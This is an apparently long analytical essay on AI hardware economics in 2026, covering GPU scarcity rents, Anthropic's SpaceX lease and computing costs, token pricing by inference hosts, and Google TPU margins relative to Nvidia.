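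These swings look like the fixed-capacity case, in which demand sets the rental price and the owners of scarce machines keep the excess over cost as scarcity rent. At 10% interest and with every hour sold, the B200 in the earlier example costs $2.24 an hour. Ornn's early-March price of $2.31 barely covered that. Its price exceeded the cost by $2.71 in late April and by $6.83 in late November, even after prices had fallen. Nvidia's margin on the chip accounts for about $1.03 of the $2.24, so by November the scarcity rent on a short-term B200 was more than six times Nvidia's margin.

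Few clouds collected that much on most of their chips, because they had signed long contracts before prices rose. CoreWeave's operating margin was only 6% in the September quarter, when short-term rents were near their peak. SemiAnalysis expected the main winners to be providers with short contracts, many H100s or new capacity about to open. Some of the gain from higher prices went to customers instead, since a company with an old, cheap lease could divide up its cluster and sublet it. SemiAnalysis heard of renters doing so.

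### The case for replacement cost

Rents may also have risen because equivalent new hardware became more expensive. The value of a chip that a cloud already owns depends on what it would cost to replace. Temple 8, an investor's blog, argues that higher prices for high-bandwidth memory make a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 more expensive to replace a year later, so the installed chip gains value.

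The timing in early 2026 supports the argument. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types of server memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server builders then raised their prices by much more than their component costs rose. Some clouds delayed or abandoned projects because the expected return was too low. More expensive memory can therefore raise rental prices the way a higher chip price does, by slowing the construction of new capacity.

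Matsuoka's cost model can be used to check the size of the effect. In this model, a B200 reads data from memory as fast as a GB300, so the newer chip is a reasonable replacement for generating text. A new GB300 costs $2.75 an hour, or $3.37 with 10% interest, and a further 15% on the price of the machine would bring that to about $3.81. Replacement cost could therefore explain a B200 rent of up to almost $4, which covers much of the rise in March and April but less than half of the $9.07 that Ornn recorded in November.

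For the H100 the same method gives a lower value, because the chip moves only about 38% as much data in an hour. Text generation alone would justify a rent of about $1.28, compared with the $2.35 customers were paying in March. However, some training work costs less on H100s than on newer chips, and the method doesn't account for that.

Rents at different contract lengths provide a separate check. Silicon Data found that between May and November, B200 rents rose 28% for short-term rentals, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. A lasting increase in replacement cost should have raised rents on longer contracts about as much as on short ones. The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that customers expected part of the shortage to pass.

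### What Anthropic paid for Colossus 1

The largest publicly reported lease of this period is a useful check on the indexes. xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s.

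A month has about 730 hours, so the implied rate is:

$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 × 730) = $7.78 per GPU-hour

With 200,000 GPUs it is $8.56. Both figures look too high for the time. In April the midpoint for a one-year H100 contract was $2.40, and Ornn's price for the newer B200 had just reached $4.95. Electricity can't explain the difference, because Matsuoka puts the site's power at about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, which costs about 12 cents an hour at the model's electricity price.

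The most likely explanation is that the fee covers more than Colossus 1. According to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced in Willison (2026), the agreements give Anthropic capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", and Colossus II is a newer and larger site. If so, dividing the fee by Colossus 1's chips alone overstates the rate, and $7.78 per GPU-hour is best read as an upper limit. At an average of $5 per GPU-hour, the fee would pay for about 342,000 GPUs. Anthropic may also have paid extra to get a very large block of chips immediately, with the option to give it up on 90 days' notice.

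Even so, the lease terms were favorable to SpaceX. At $52,500 per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, as in the B200 example, the 220,000 GPUs would have cost $11.6 billion. The fee would cover that in a little over nine months, before power and staff. Counting the chips at the second site would lengthen the payback period, but it would have to be several times longer to approach the four years in the example.

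The two companies later enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared their filings and found that by October the fee had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements. Either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. Full delivery was due in December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). In November, large customers were paying SpaceX $10 to $12 an hour per Blackwell chip, and at those rates $3.1 billion a month would rent between 354,000 and 425,000 chips. The real number is probably higher, because the lease includes older and cheaper GPUs.

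SpaceX's prices to other customers show how quickly the scarcity rent can shrink. In November it cut the rate for small Blackwell clusters from $15 or more to the $10 to $12 that its largest tenants paid. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the cut as the end of the premium that smaller renters had paid for scarce chips. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is now offering for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below Ornn's price. At that rate the cluster would bring in about $180 million a month, a small part of the $3.1 billion.

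Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the company would not keep the lease past the middle of 2027, but Musk says Anthropic will very probably stay and wants much more capacity. If rents keep falling, the short notice period lets Anthropic threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowers the price. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find other tenants for hundreds of thousands of GPUs while its own new sites and Nvidia's partners were adding more.

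## Inference hosts and AI labs: from hourly cost to token price

Most people who use AI pay for a model's output rather than for time on a chip. Producing that output with a trained model is called inference. An inference host runs models, often ones that other firms developed, and bills by the token. It may own its accelerators or rent them from a cloud. An AI lab such as Anthropic sells the output of its own models and also pays to train them. Hosts and labs both bear chip costs by the hour and have to recover the chip vendor's margin through a price per token.

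### Converting an hourly cost

The conversion needs the number of tokens a chip can produce in an hour and the share of that capacity the host actually uses:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens per hour at full load ÷ share of capacity used

In a benchmark by Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a B200 processed 8,903 tokens a second, or 32.05 million an hour. At the earlier estimate of $1.85 an hour and with no idle capacity, the cost is:

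$1.85 ÷ 32.05 = $0.058 per million tokens

Nvidia's margin on the chip is about 2.5 cents of that, or 44%. The share is the same as in the hourly cost because the conversion divides every part of the cost by the same number of tokens.

Few customers could buy tokens at close to 5.8 cents per million, for three reasons. The first is response speed. A chip serves many users in a batch, reading the model's parameters from memory to produce the next token for all of them. A larger batch spreads that work over more tokens, but each user waits longer for the next one. When the chip ran at 8,903 tokens a second, each user received only about 20 a second. Ibarra and colleagues put the B200's cost at 22 cents per million tokens when each user receives 100 a second. Their published ratios imply an hourly cost of about $1.73, so the chip was processing about 7.8 million tokens an hour, a quarter of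 its best rate. At $1.85 an hour, the cost would be 24 cents per million, including 10 cents of chip margin.

The mix of input and output also matters. The 8,903 tokens include both the prompts the chip read and the text it wrote, in a ratio of about eight to one. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, explain that these tasks strain different parts of a chip. Reading a long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, while writing a quick answer uses all the memory bandwidth and leaves those units nearly idle. The researchers found that jobs on the same eight-GPU B200 machine differed by up to 45 times in their use of a single resource.

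Labs and hosts therefore charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the ratio is five to one for Anthropic's Opus and six to one for OpenAI's Sol. In the benchmark, eight million input tokens and one million output tokens cost 52 cents to serve. A host with a five-to-one price ratio would break even at 4 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens. A customer with short prompts and long answers would cost more per token to serve than that average.

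The third reason is idle capacity. If a host served users at 100 tokens a second but used only half of its chip's capacity at that speed, the cost would be 47 cents per million tokens, eight times the best case, and the chip margin would be 21 cents.

### What low demand does to the cost

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026), an independent researcher, measured how much the cost per token changes with demand. Patil used a machine with two H100s, which Microsoft's cloud lists at $13.96 an hour, to test three open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them. Each model ran at two levels of numerical precision, and Patil sent each of the six set-ups requests at seven rates, from 1 to 200 a second, with 512-token prompts and 256-token answers. The cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens, which is the range Matsuoka cites.

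The top figure came from the model Mixtral 8x7B, which ran on both GPUs. One request a second yields 256 output tokens a second, or 0.92 million an hour. Dividing the hourly cost of $13.96 by 0.92 million tokens gives about $15 per million, close to the top figure. With enough requests to fill the machine, the same set-up cost $0.87 per million tokens, or 17.5 times less.

The lowest figure appears to come from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that needed only one GPU. At one request a second, it would cost $7.57 per million tokens. Patil measured a 36.3-fold drop in cost at full load, which brings the figure to $0.21. The 73-fold range therefore combines a factor of about 36 for load with a factor of two for the number of GPUs. Removing the chip vendor's margin would lower every figure in the study by about the same percentage, so the range would still be about 73-fold.

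A large host would rarely reach the top of that range, because requests from thousands of customers keep its machines busy. The range is more relevant to a company that runs a model on its own server for its own staff. Patil's prompts were random text, and the models were small by current standards. On an older GPU, the A100, the cost of a given set-up varied by a factor of only 7 to 11. Even so, the results help explain why companies use hosts. A host can pay Nvidia's full margin, add its own and still charge far less per token than a company would spend on a mostly idle server.

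### One model, several set-ups

Hosts that sell the same model can have very different costs, as with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates the cost of running it on H100s. An eight-GPU machine costs $350,000, spread over two years, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $21 an hour, or about $2.60 per GPU. The last column below counts only the electricity, as if the host had received its machines for free.

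| Hardware and use | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million output tokens | Electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, about 16 users | 17 | $21 | $1.02 |
| 8 H100s, about 100 users | 6 | $9.41 | $0.45 |
| 96 H100s, fully loaded | not given | $0.26 | $0.01 |

Even with a free eight-GPU machine, a host running DeepSeek-R1 at a usable speed would spend four times as much per token on electricity as the large cluster spends on everything. The model uses only some of its parts for each token. On a large cluster, each GPU can hold a few of those parts and use them for many users' requests at once, so it produces 2,787 tokens a second instead of about 34. But the cluster needs customers for nearly a billion tokens an hour. At 10% of that volume, its cost would be $2.60 per million tokens. According to the analysis, scale solves the problem of idle hardware but makes the market more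 concentrated.

Hosts' prices depend on competition as well as on these costs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared prices with costs for Meta's Llama 3 models, using 2024 prices and an H100 rent of $2 an hour. The host Fireworks charged 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 90 cents for the 70-billion-parameter model. Hosts appeared to charge less than twice what the GPUs cost to rent, so more than half of the price went to GPU rental. That is a thin margin for a business that also has to pay for software, staff and idle machines, as one would expect when several firms sell the same model.

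With margins that thin, a host's costs depend heavily on when and how it obtained its chips. The table applies the B200 throughput figures to four hourly costs, assuming every chip is fully used. Two of those costs are rents, taken from Ornn's index prices in the previous section.

| How the host gets a B200 | Cost per hour | Per million tokens, 20 tokens/s per user | Per million tokens, 100 tokens/s per user |
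|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it at production cost (hypothetical) | $1.04 | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Buys it for $35,000 | $1.85 | $0.06 | $0.24 |
| Rents it in early March 2026 | $2.31 | $0.07 | $0.30 |
| Rents it in late November 2026 | $9.07 | $0.28 | $1.16 |

Nvidia's margin makes a 1.8-fold difference between the first two rows. The change in rents during 2026 makes an almost fourfold difference, and so does the choice of response speed. So if two hosts charge very different prices for the same model, the chip vendor's margin is unlikely to be the reason unless one of them designs its own chips.

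PitchBook claims that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving and that private lenders fund the difference. Both claims could be true of some hosts and false of others. At 50 cents per million tokens for the faster service, a host that owned its B200s would earn a good margin, while one that rented them at November's index price would lose more than half of what it spent.

Matsuoka argues that the advantage of owning older chips can last. A host whose hardware is paid off can profit at any price above its running costs, including prices at which a newcomer would lose money. But older chips have less memory, so they are cheapest for models that fit on a few of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, needs about 750 gigabytes for its parameters alone, which takes about ten H100s but only three GB300s.

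Matsuoka also puts GLM-5.2's price at about one-sixth that of the proprietary models it matches on coding benchmarks. Chip margin can't explain much of that gap either. Even if GLM-5.2's hosts paid no chip margin and the labs paid all of it, the difference would be less than a factor of two. The rest has to come from the size and speed of the models and from what the labs add for training, staff and profit.

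### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic amended its IPO prospectus on November 2, 2026, to add its third-quarter results. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter and $18.81 billion over nine months. The table combines those figures with growth rates from Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. The table's first-quarter revenue and computing figures are approximate.

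| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

The research firm Sacra cautions that Anthropic's computing expense includes spending beyond serving customers, so the share can't be used to calculate a gross margin. Training new models is the obvious example of that other spending.

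Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that leases planes and must pay for them whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, revenue grew by 144% and computing costs by only 64%, so computing costs fell as a share of revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing, about half of its total, under short-term commitments. According to the filing, this computing cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts.

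TechCrunch linked the weaker margin to deals with smaller clouds such as Britain's Nscale, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The SpaceX lease may be another large part of the $5.0 billion, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice. At the original fee of $1.25 billion a month, it would have cost $3.75 billion over the quarter.

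*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on the short-term computing. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. An 11% lower price for the short-term computing would also have erased the loss. Adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and share-based pay, better shows the effect of computing costs. It fell from 19% to 15%.

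Most of the extra cost was scarcity rent, which went to the clouds that had machines available, and little of it was a higher chip markup. Nvidia gains later if those clouds spend the money on more GPUs.

### Did customers pay more per token?

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's customers paid less. Nolan quotes the filing as saying that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been. Revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. To keep it at $2.08 with the same usage, Anthropic would have had to raise its prices by about 21%.

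So Anthropic absorbed the higher computing costs in its margin in the third quarter, probably because of competition. A lab can pass on a cost increase more easily when its rivals face the same increase, but Google, for example, runs its models on chips it designs itself. 吕's outlet, Yicai, also reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic first filed its prospectus.

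That doesn't settle the pass-through rate, which depends on the cost of each token as well as its price. A new model version that needs less computing per token could cost less to run even when each hour of computing costs more. In that case Anthropic's price cuts could have passed on part of a saving. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the filing gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to require such figures, as it requires oil companies to report output, prices and production costs.

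Anthropic expects to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity in data centers that partners run for it. It has also signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. Leasing the chips removes the cloud provider's margin on them, but Anthropic still pays the chip supplier's margin and the cost of financing. For one $63 billion lease, banks and Blackstone will fund a company that buys the chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults, much as Nvidia guarantees some clouds' obligations.

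The long contracts lower the hourly cost but raise the risk of paying for idle chips. 吕 reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter. If that were its whole computing expense, Anthropic would need about $30 billion of revenue a quarter to keep computing at 58% of revenue. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, quotes the company's warning that its revenue depends mainly on use and that long-term contracts cover little of it.

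Some of the clouds that sell Anthropic computing also sell its models. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. A cloud that does both can earn a margin on the chips and a fee on the tokens, so a discount on one could be offset by a higher charge on the other. Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each cloud or earns through each.

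### Software at a flat price

Many people use a lab's model through another company's software, such as a coding tool with a flat monthly fee. The software company pays the lab for each token its customers use. If a subscription costs $20 a month and the lab charges an average of $3 per million tokens, a customer who uses 4 million tokens a month costs the company $12, and one who uses 20 million costs it $60.

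McDougall and colleagues describe a similar problem for clouds that rent out GPUs at a single hourly rate. A rival that charges by consumption can attract the light users, who are cheap to serve, and leave the first cloud with the heavy ones. A firm that sells flat subscriptions faces the same danger and can respond by limiting use without changing the price.

In June 2025, Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, changed its $20-a-month Pro plan. It replaced a limit of 500 fast requests a month, whatever their length, with $20 of model use measured at the labs' token prices. In July the company explained that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, apologized for how it had handled the change and offered refunds for unexpected charges. Customers who made long requests got less for the same $20, while light users noticed little difference. The cause was the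 number of tokens per request, not a chip markup passed on to subscribers.

By a rough calculation, a subscriber would notice little of such a markup. Suppose the whole $20 subscription goes to a lab that spends 58% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. If all of that $11.60 paid for B200s at cost, 44%, or about $5.10, would be Nvidia's chip margin. The real figure is probably lower for Anthropic, which also uses chips from Google and Amazon. If Nvidia halved the B200's $35,000 price and every firm along the way passed on its full saving, the subscription would become about $3 cheaper.

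## Google's TPU: the cost to Google and the price to others

Google began work on its own AI chip in 2013, after calculating that it would otherwise have to double its number of data centers to deploy AI at scale, according to Patel and colleagues. The chips went into production in 2016 and Google's cloud has rented them out since 2018, but Google kept most of them for its own products. It now also sells complete TPU systems to other companies, including competitors. Comparing the total cost of ownership (TCO) of a TPU, for Google and for outside customers, with that of an Nvidia GPU gives an idea of who keeps the saving.

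### What Broadcom earns on a TPU

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, its main design partner, while TSMC and the usual memory makers produce the parts. Patel and colleagues describe Broadcom's margin as hefty but well below Nvidia's on its GPUs and the processors, switches and cables around them.

Broadcom doesn't publish the margin on its custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs. Broadcom (2026) reported semiconductor revenue of $20.8 billion and software revenue of $8.8 billion for the quarter to August 2, with an adjusted gross margin of 75% for the whole company. On the earnings call, finance chief Amie Thuener first put the semiconductor division's gross margin at 76% and later corrected it to 67%, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The correction fits the accounts. Software made up 30% of revenue and earned 94%, so:

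0.70 × 67% + 0.30 × 94% = 75%

The division also sells networking chips and ordinary semiconductors. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the custom accelerators have a lower margin than Broadcom's other products, so their margin is probably below 67%. They brought in 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue, or about $12.2 billion. If everything else in the division had a 75% margin, the custom accelerators had a 61% margin.

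Broadcom's forecast for the next quarter implies a similar figure. The company expected revenue of $34.8 billion at a gross margin of 73%. If the software margin stays at 94%, the semiconductor division would add about $3.3 billion of gross profit on $5.3 billion of extra revenue, a 62% margin on the increase. Nearly all of that extra revenue comes from AI chips. Rounding in the published figures could move the 62% by several percentage points either way.

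A 60% gross margin means a price of 2.5 times cost, compared with about 5.5 times for the B200. Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, has as much memory as Nvidia's GB200, so its production cost may not be far from the B200's $6,400. At that cost and a 60% margin, Broadcom would charge $16,000, which is $19,000 less than Nvidia charges for a B200. Over four years of constant use, the difference comes to 54 cents an hour.

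Google pays less margin than Nvidia's customers, but its supplier, Broadcom, is still very profitable. Broadcom's semiconductor division spends 6% of its revenue on operating expenses and keeps 61% as operating profit, not far below Nvidia's 67%. Chief executive Hock Tan told analysts to look at operating margin and "stop focusing on gross margin".

Memory lowers Broadcom's percentage margin. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, which summarizes an earlier call, describes HBM as a pass-through item, meaning that Broadcom bills customers for the memory and adds little or nothing. If memory prices doubled, a chip like the B200 would cost $3,700 more to make. A TPU buyer who paid only the extra cost would pay about 11 cents more per hour. If Nvidia instead raised its price by 2.3 times the increase in its cost, as in the earlier example of its forecast margin, a GPU buyer would pay 24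 cents more. However, CRN writes that Broadcom doesn't supply memory, which is hard to reconcile with Thuener's remark that the growing memory content of custom chips dilutes the margin.

Google has also brought in a second design partner, MediaTek of Taiwan. For the eighth generation, Broadcom is working on the inference chip, the 8i, and MediaTek on the training chip, the 8t. 黃 (2026), in *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金*, cites the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who expects MediaTek to become the only design supplier from about the ninth generation. But Tan told investors that Broadcom has a long-term agreement to develop future TPUs and supply tens of billions of dollars' worth a year, and that it was shipping the 8i before MediaTek's 8t, which had started earlier. In either case, a credible second partner gives Google a way to push down Broadcom's margin without designing every circuit itself.

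### The estimates of November 2025

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that an hour of Ironwood cost Google about 44% less than an hour of GB200. An outside customer renting Ironwood from Google's cloud could pay up to about 30% less. If an hour of GB200 costs 100, an hour of Ironwood costs Google about 56 and could cost the renter as little as about 70.

The saving is 44 points. The renter gets 30 of them, or about two thirds, and Google keeps 14, which is 20% of the price it charges. These figures assume the full discount of "up to" 30%. At a 20% discount, the price would be 80, the renter would get 45% of the saving and Google's margin would be 30%. Patel and colleagues based the 30% discount on what they think Anthropic pays, which they put near the bottom of the prices they had heard, so other customers probably get less than two thirds of the saving.

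They also estimated Anthropic's rent at $1.60 per TPU-hour, which at a 30% discount implies about $2.29 for the GB200 and $1.28 for Google's own cost.

An Ironwood's peak computing speed and memory bandwidth are also about 10% lower than a GB200's, which shrinks Google's advantage to 38% and the renter's to 22% per unit of peak performance. Real software never reaches the peak. As a rule of thumb, Patel and colleagues assume that training on Nvidia GPUs achieves 30% of it. They think Anthropic can reach 40% on TPUs, because it employs former Google compiler engineers and because Google states its peak speeds more conservatively than Nvidia does.

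At 40%, Anthropic would pay 52% less for the same training work than it would on a GB300. At 19%, it would save nothing. A customer without Anthropic's engineers could pay 41% less per hour than it would for a GB300 and still save nothing on the work.

### The benchmark of September 2026

Ibarra and colleagues later measured Ironwood's speed directly by running Qwen3.5 397B, a large open-weight model, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. Prompts were about 8,000 tokens and answers about 1,000, and all three chips stored the model's numbers in eight bits. Google had picked this model as the first to optimize for its new software for outside customers, and its engineers spent hundreds of hours on the tuning, so the results are close to the best that those customers could expect.

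The speeds are measurements, but the dollar figures are not. They rest on a cost model from SemiAnalysis, the firm that ran the benchmark, which sells the full model to subscribers. In it, Ironwood's internal TCO is $1.03 per chip-hour. The external TCO, for an AI lab that buys the chips and runs them itself, follows from two published results. When each user received about 20 tokens a second, Ironwood produced 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the internal cost and 50.4% more at the external cost. The tokens are the same in both cases, so:

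external TCO = $1.03 × 1.767 ÷ 1.504 = $1.21

The equivalent figures for the B300, 130.2% and 96.0%, also give $1.21. Google's margin is then 18 cents, or 15% of the buyer's total cost. As a share of the hardware price alone it would be higher, because the buyer pays for power, buildings and staff separately. If those came to a third of the $1.03, the margin would be about 21%.

By the same method, the B200 costs $1.73 an hour and the B300 $2.26. The buyer of an Ironwood therefore saves 52 cents an hour compared with a B200, or 74% of the 70-cent gap between the B200 and Google's own cost. In the November estimates, which covered renting, the share was two thirds.

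How much of the saving the buyer gets depends on the speed of the service, because Google's margin adds the same 18 cents to every hour while the tokens per hour vary. The table shows the cost of a million tokens, counting both input and output:

| Setting | B200 | Ironwood, outside buyer | Ironwood, Google | Buyer's share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second per user | $0.054 | $0.036 | $0.031 | 77% |
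| 100 tokens a second per user | $0.222 | $0.181 | $0.154 | 60% |
| Half of all answers finished within 20 seconds | $0.106 | $0.098 | $0.083 | 35% |

The first row includes the highest-throughput result, where Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens a second and the B200 processed 8,903. In the second row, Ironwood is about 14% slower than the B200 and saves money only because its hourly price is lower. The B300 costs $0.276 in that setting, so Ironwood's saving is 34% against the newer GPU, compared with 19% against the B200.

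The estimate of Google's internal cost fell by about a fifth between the two sets, from $1.28 to $1.03. Cheaper systems or different assumptions about interest and service life could explain the drop. If the newer figure also applies to the chips Anthropic rents at $1.60, Google's margin on them is 36% rather than 20%.

The $1.03 is also almost the same as the $1.04 hourly cost, in the earlier example, of a B200 whose chip sold at production cost. The two figures come from different models, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that Google's advantage over a B200 is about as large as Nvidia's margin on the chip, and that Google makes up for Broadcom's margin by saving on the rest of the system.

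### Where Nvidia's chips cost less

Even in this benchmark, the B200 was cheaper than Ironwood when the median answer took about 30 seconds, though Ironwood was cheaper again at longer times. Users also waited longer for the first word from Ironwood, an average of 5.4 seconds at its best throughput, against 3.8 for the B200 and 2.4 for the B300.

Nvidia's chips also lead when they use four-bit numbers, which need less memory and less arithmetic. Ironwood can't calculate with them directly. Ibarra and colleagues left four-bit results out of the main comparison because four-bit numbers make the model's answers slightly worse, but the Nvidia chip would be cheaper for a host that accepts the loss of quality.

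A bigger problem for Ironwood is the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked GPUs. Large hosts often have one group of chips process prompts and another generate answers, to tune each group for its task. Google does this for its own Gemini models, but in September the software it offered outside customers wasn't yet fully optimized for it. GB300s that split the work this way did about 30% more work per dollar, at moderate response times, than TPUs that didn't. According to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*, that comparison used Google's internal cost. At the outside buyer's $1.21, the GB300's lead would be about 53%. Ibarra and colleagues expected the gap to close within a few months as the software improved.

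Some models run inefficiently on Ironwood, which multiplies numbers on grids of 256 by 256 cells. When a model's internal dimensions are smaller than the grid, the chip fills the empty cells with zeros. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses a dimension of 64 in one of its main steps, which limits that step to 25% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. GPUs work on smaller blocks, so they waste little capacity. A company that wants to serve such a model on Ironwood has to write new low-level code before it can benefit from the chip's lower hourly price.

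### The list price and the cloud's profit

Patel and colleagues say that no major TPU customer pays anything close to Google's list price. In November 2025, Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, had a list price of $2.70 per chip-hour, 69% more than Anthropic's estimated rent for the much more capable Ironwood.

The list price can distort comparisons between chips. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis used it to calculate that Trillium delivered one-fifth as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected to the use of the list price and to the software, which was only a couple of months old. Price can't explain the whole gap, because Trillium would have to rent for 54 cents an hour to close it through price alone.

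Google Cloud's operating profit has grown much faster than its revenue. 黃 reports that revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, while operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. Operating profit therefore grew by about $7.5 billion on $15.6 billion of extra revenue, or about 48 cents per additional dollar. CoreWeave's operating margin was 6% in the same quarter.

TPUs probably contributed to the difference, but the accounts don't show their effect separately. Google Cloud also sells office software, databases, security products and access to Gemini, most of which have little to do with the cost of an accelerator. A general shortage of computing would raise the margin too.

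### Anthropic's million TPUs

Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer. In October 2025, it and Google confirmed a deal for up to one million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks for around $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud for about $42 billion.

Anthropic owns the purchased chips and puts them in buildings that Google doesn't run. Fluidstack installs and maintains them, and two former cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, supply the sites. Patel and colleagues say Broadcom sells the racks directly to Anthropic. VectorShift reports that Broadcom had told investors earlier that year that a fourth custom-chip customer, which it didn't name, had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks.

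At $10 billion for 400,000 chips, each chip costs $25,000 including its share of the rack, compared with about $35,000 for a B200 alone. Repaying $25,000 over four years at 10% interest would take 90 cents an hour. Adding the 35 cents for power and operations from the B200 example gives $1.25, before the cost of the building. That is close to the $1.21 external TCO, though both figures come from the same research firm, so the match suggests that its estimates are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate.

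The rented chips cost Anthropic more per hour but need no site or loan. At $1.60 an hour, $42 billion pays for 600,000 chips for almost exactly five years. Anthropic fixed that rate before the shortage of 2026. In late November, the Ornn index price of a B200, a chip with similar throughput, was $9.07 an hour, more than five times as much. If the estimates are right, most of the scarcity rent on those TPUs has gone to Anthropic. Google could have earned far more from the same chips by renting them out on short contracts, but it couldn't have known that in 2025, and Anthropic took on the risk that rental prices would fall.

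Anthropic's orders have grown since then. Tan said in September 2026 that Broadcom was deploying one gigawatt of Ironwood for Anthropic in 2026 and expected to add 5 gigawatts of the 8i in 2027 and 10 more in 2028. Anthropic would become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027, ahead of Google. Tan cautioned that some of this computing might come later if the buildings aren't ready.

### Selling to everyone else

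Google reported its first outside sales of TPU systems in the quarter to June 2026, as part of its cloud revenue. By the following quarter they were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that nearly 100 customers now use TPUs, including Apple, the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading, and the California Institute of Technology. Many of them may rent TPUs rather than buy them.

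Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak estimated in August that Google earns a gross margin of 30% on these systems. IEEE ComSoc quotes a forecast of 3.2 gigawatts of sales in 2027 for $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. That volume is smaller than the 5 gigawatts Broadcom expects to deploy for Anthropic alone, so either the forecasts are inconsistent or many of Anthropic's chips don't count as Google sales. Kurian does list Anthropic among the buyers of Google's systems. Google and Broadcom haven't said publicly how they divide the money when Broadcom ships directly to Anthropic.

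A TPU buyer pays margins to both Broadcom and Google. On the call, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt from its custom-chip customers, including networking, compared with about $40 billion for a competitor. Tan took this as proof that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs. But the price of a TPU system also covers Google's margin, as well as servers and memory that Broadcom may not supply. At Nowak's $26 billion, the discount from $40 billion is about 35%.

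On the same figures, Google would keep 30% of the $26 billion, or about $7.9 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom, with a 60% margin on $11.5 billion, would keep about $6.9 billion. Together that is roughly 56% of the price, which makes the price 2.3 times the cost. Nvidia's 75% margin makes it 4 times the cost. The calculation mixes two analysts' estimates and assumes Broadcom earns the same margin from every customer, so the total could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the price would still be well above cost.

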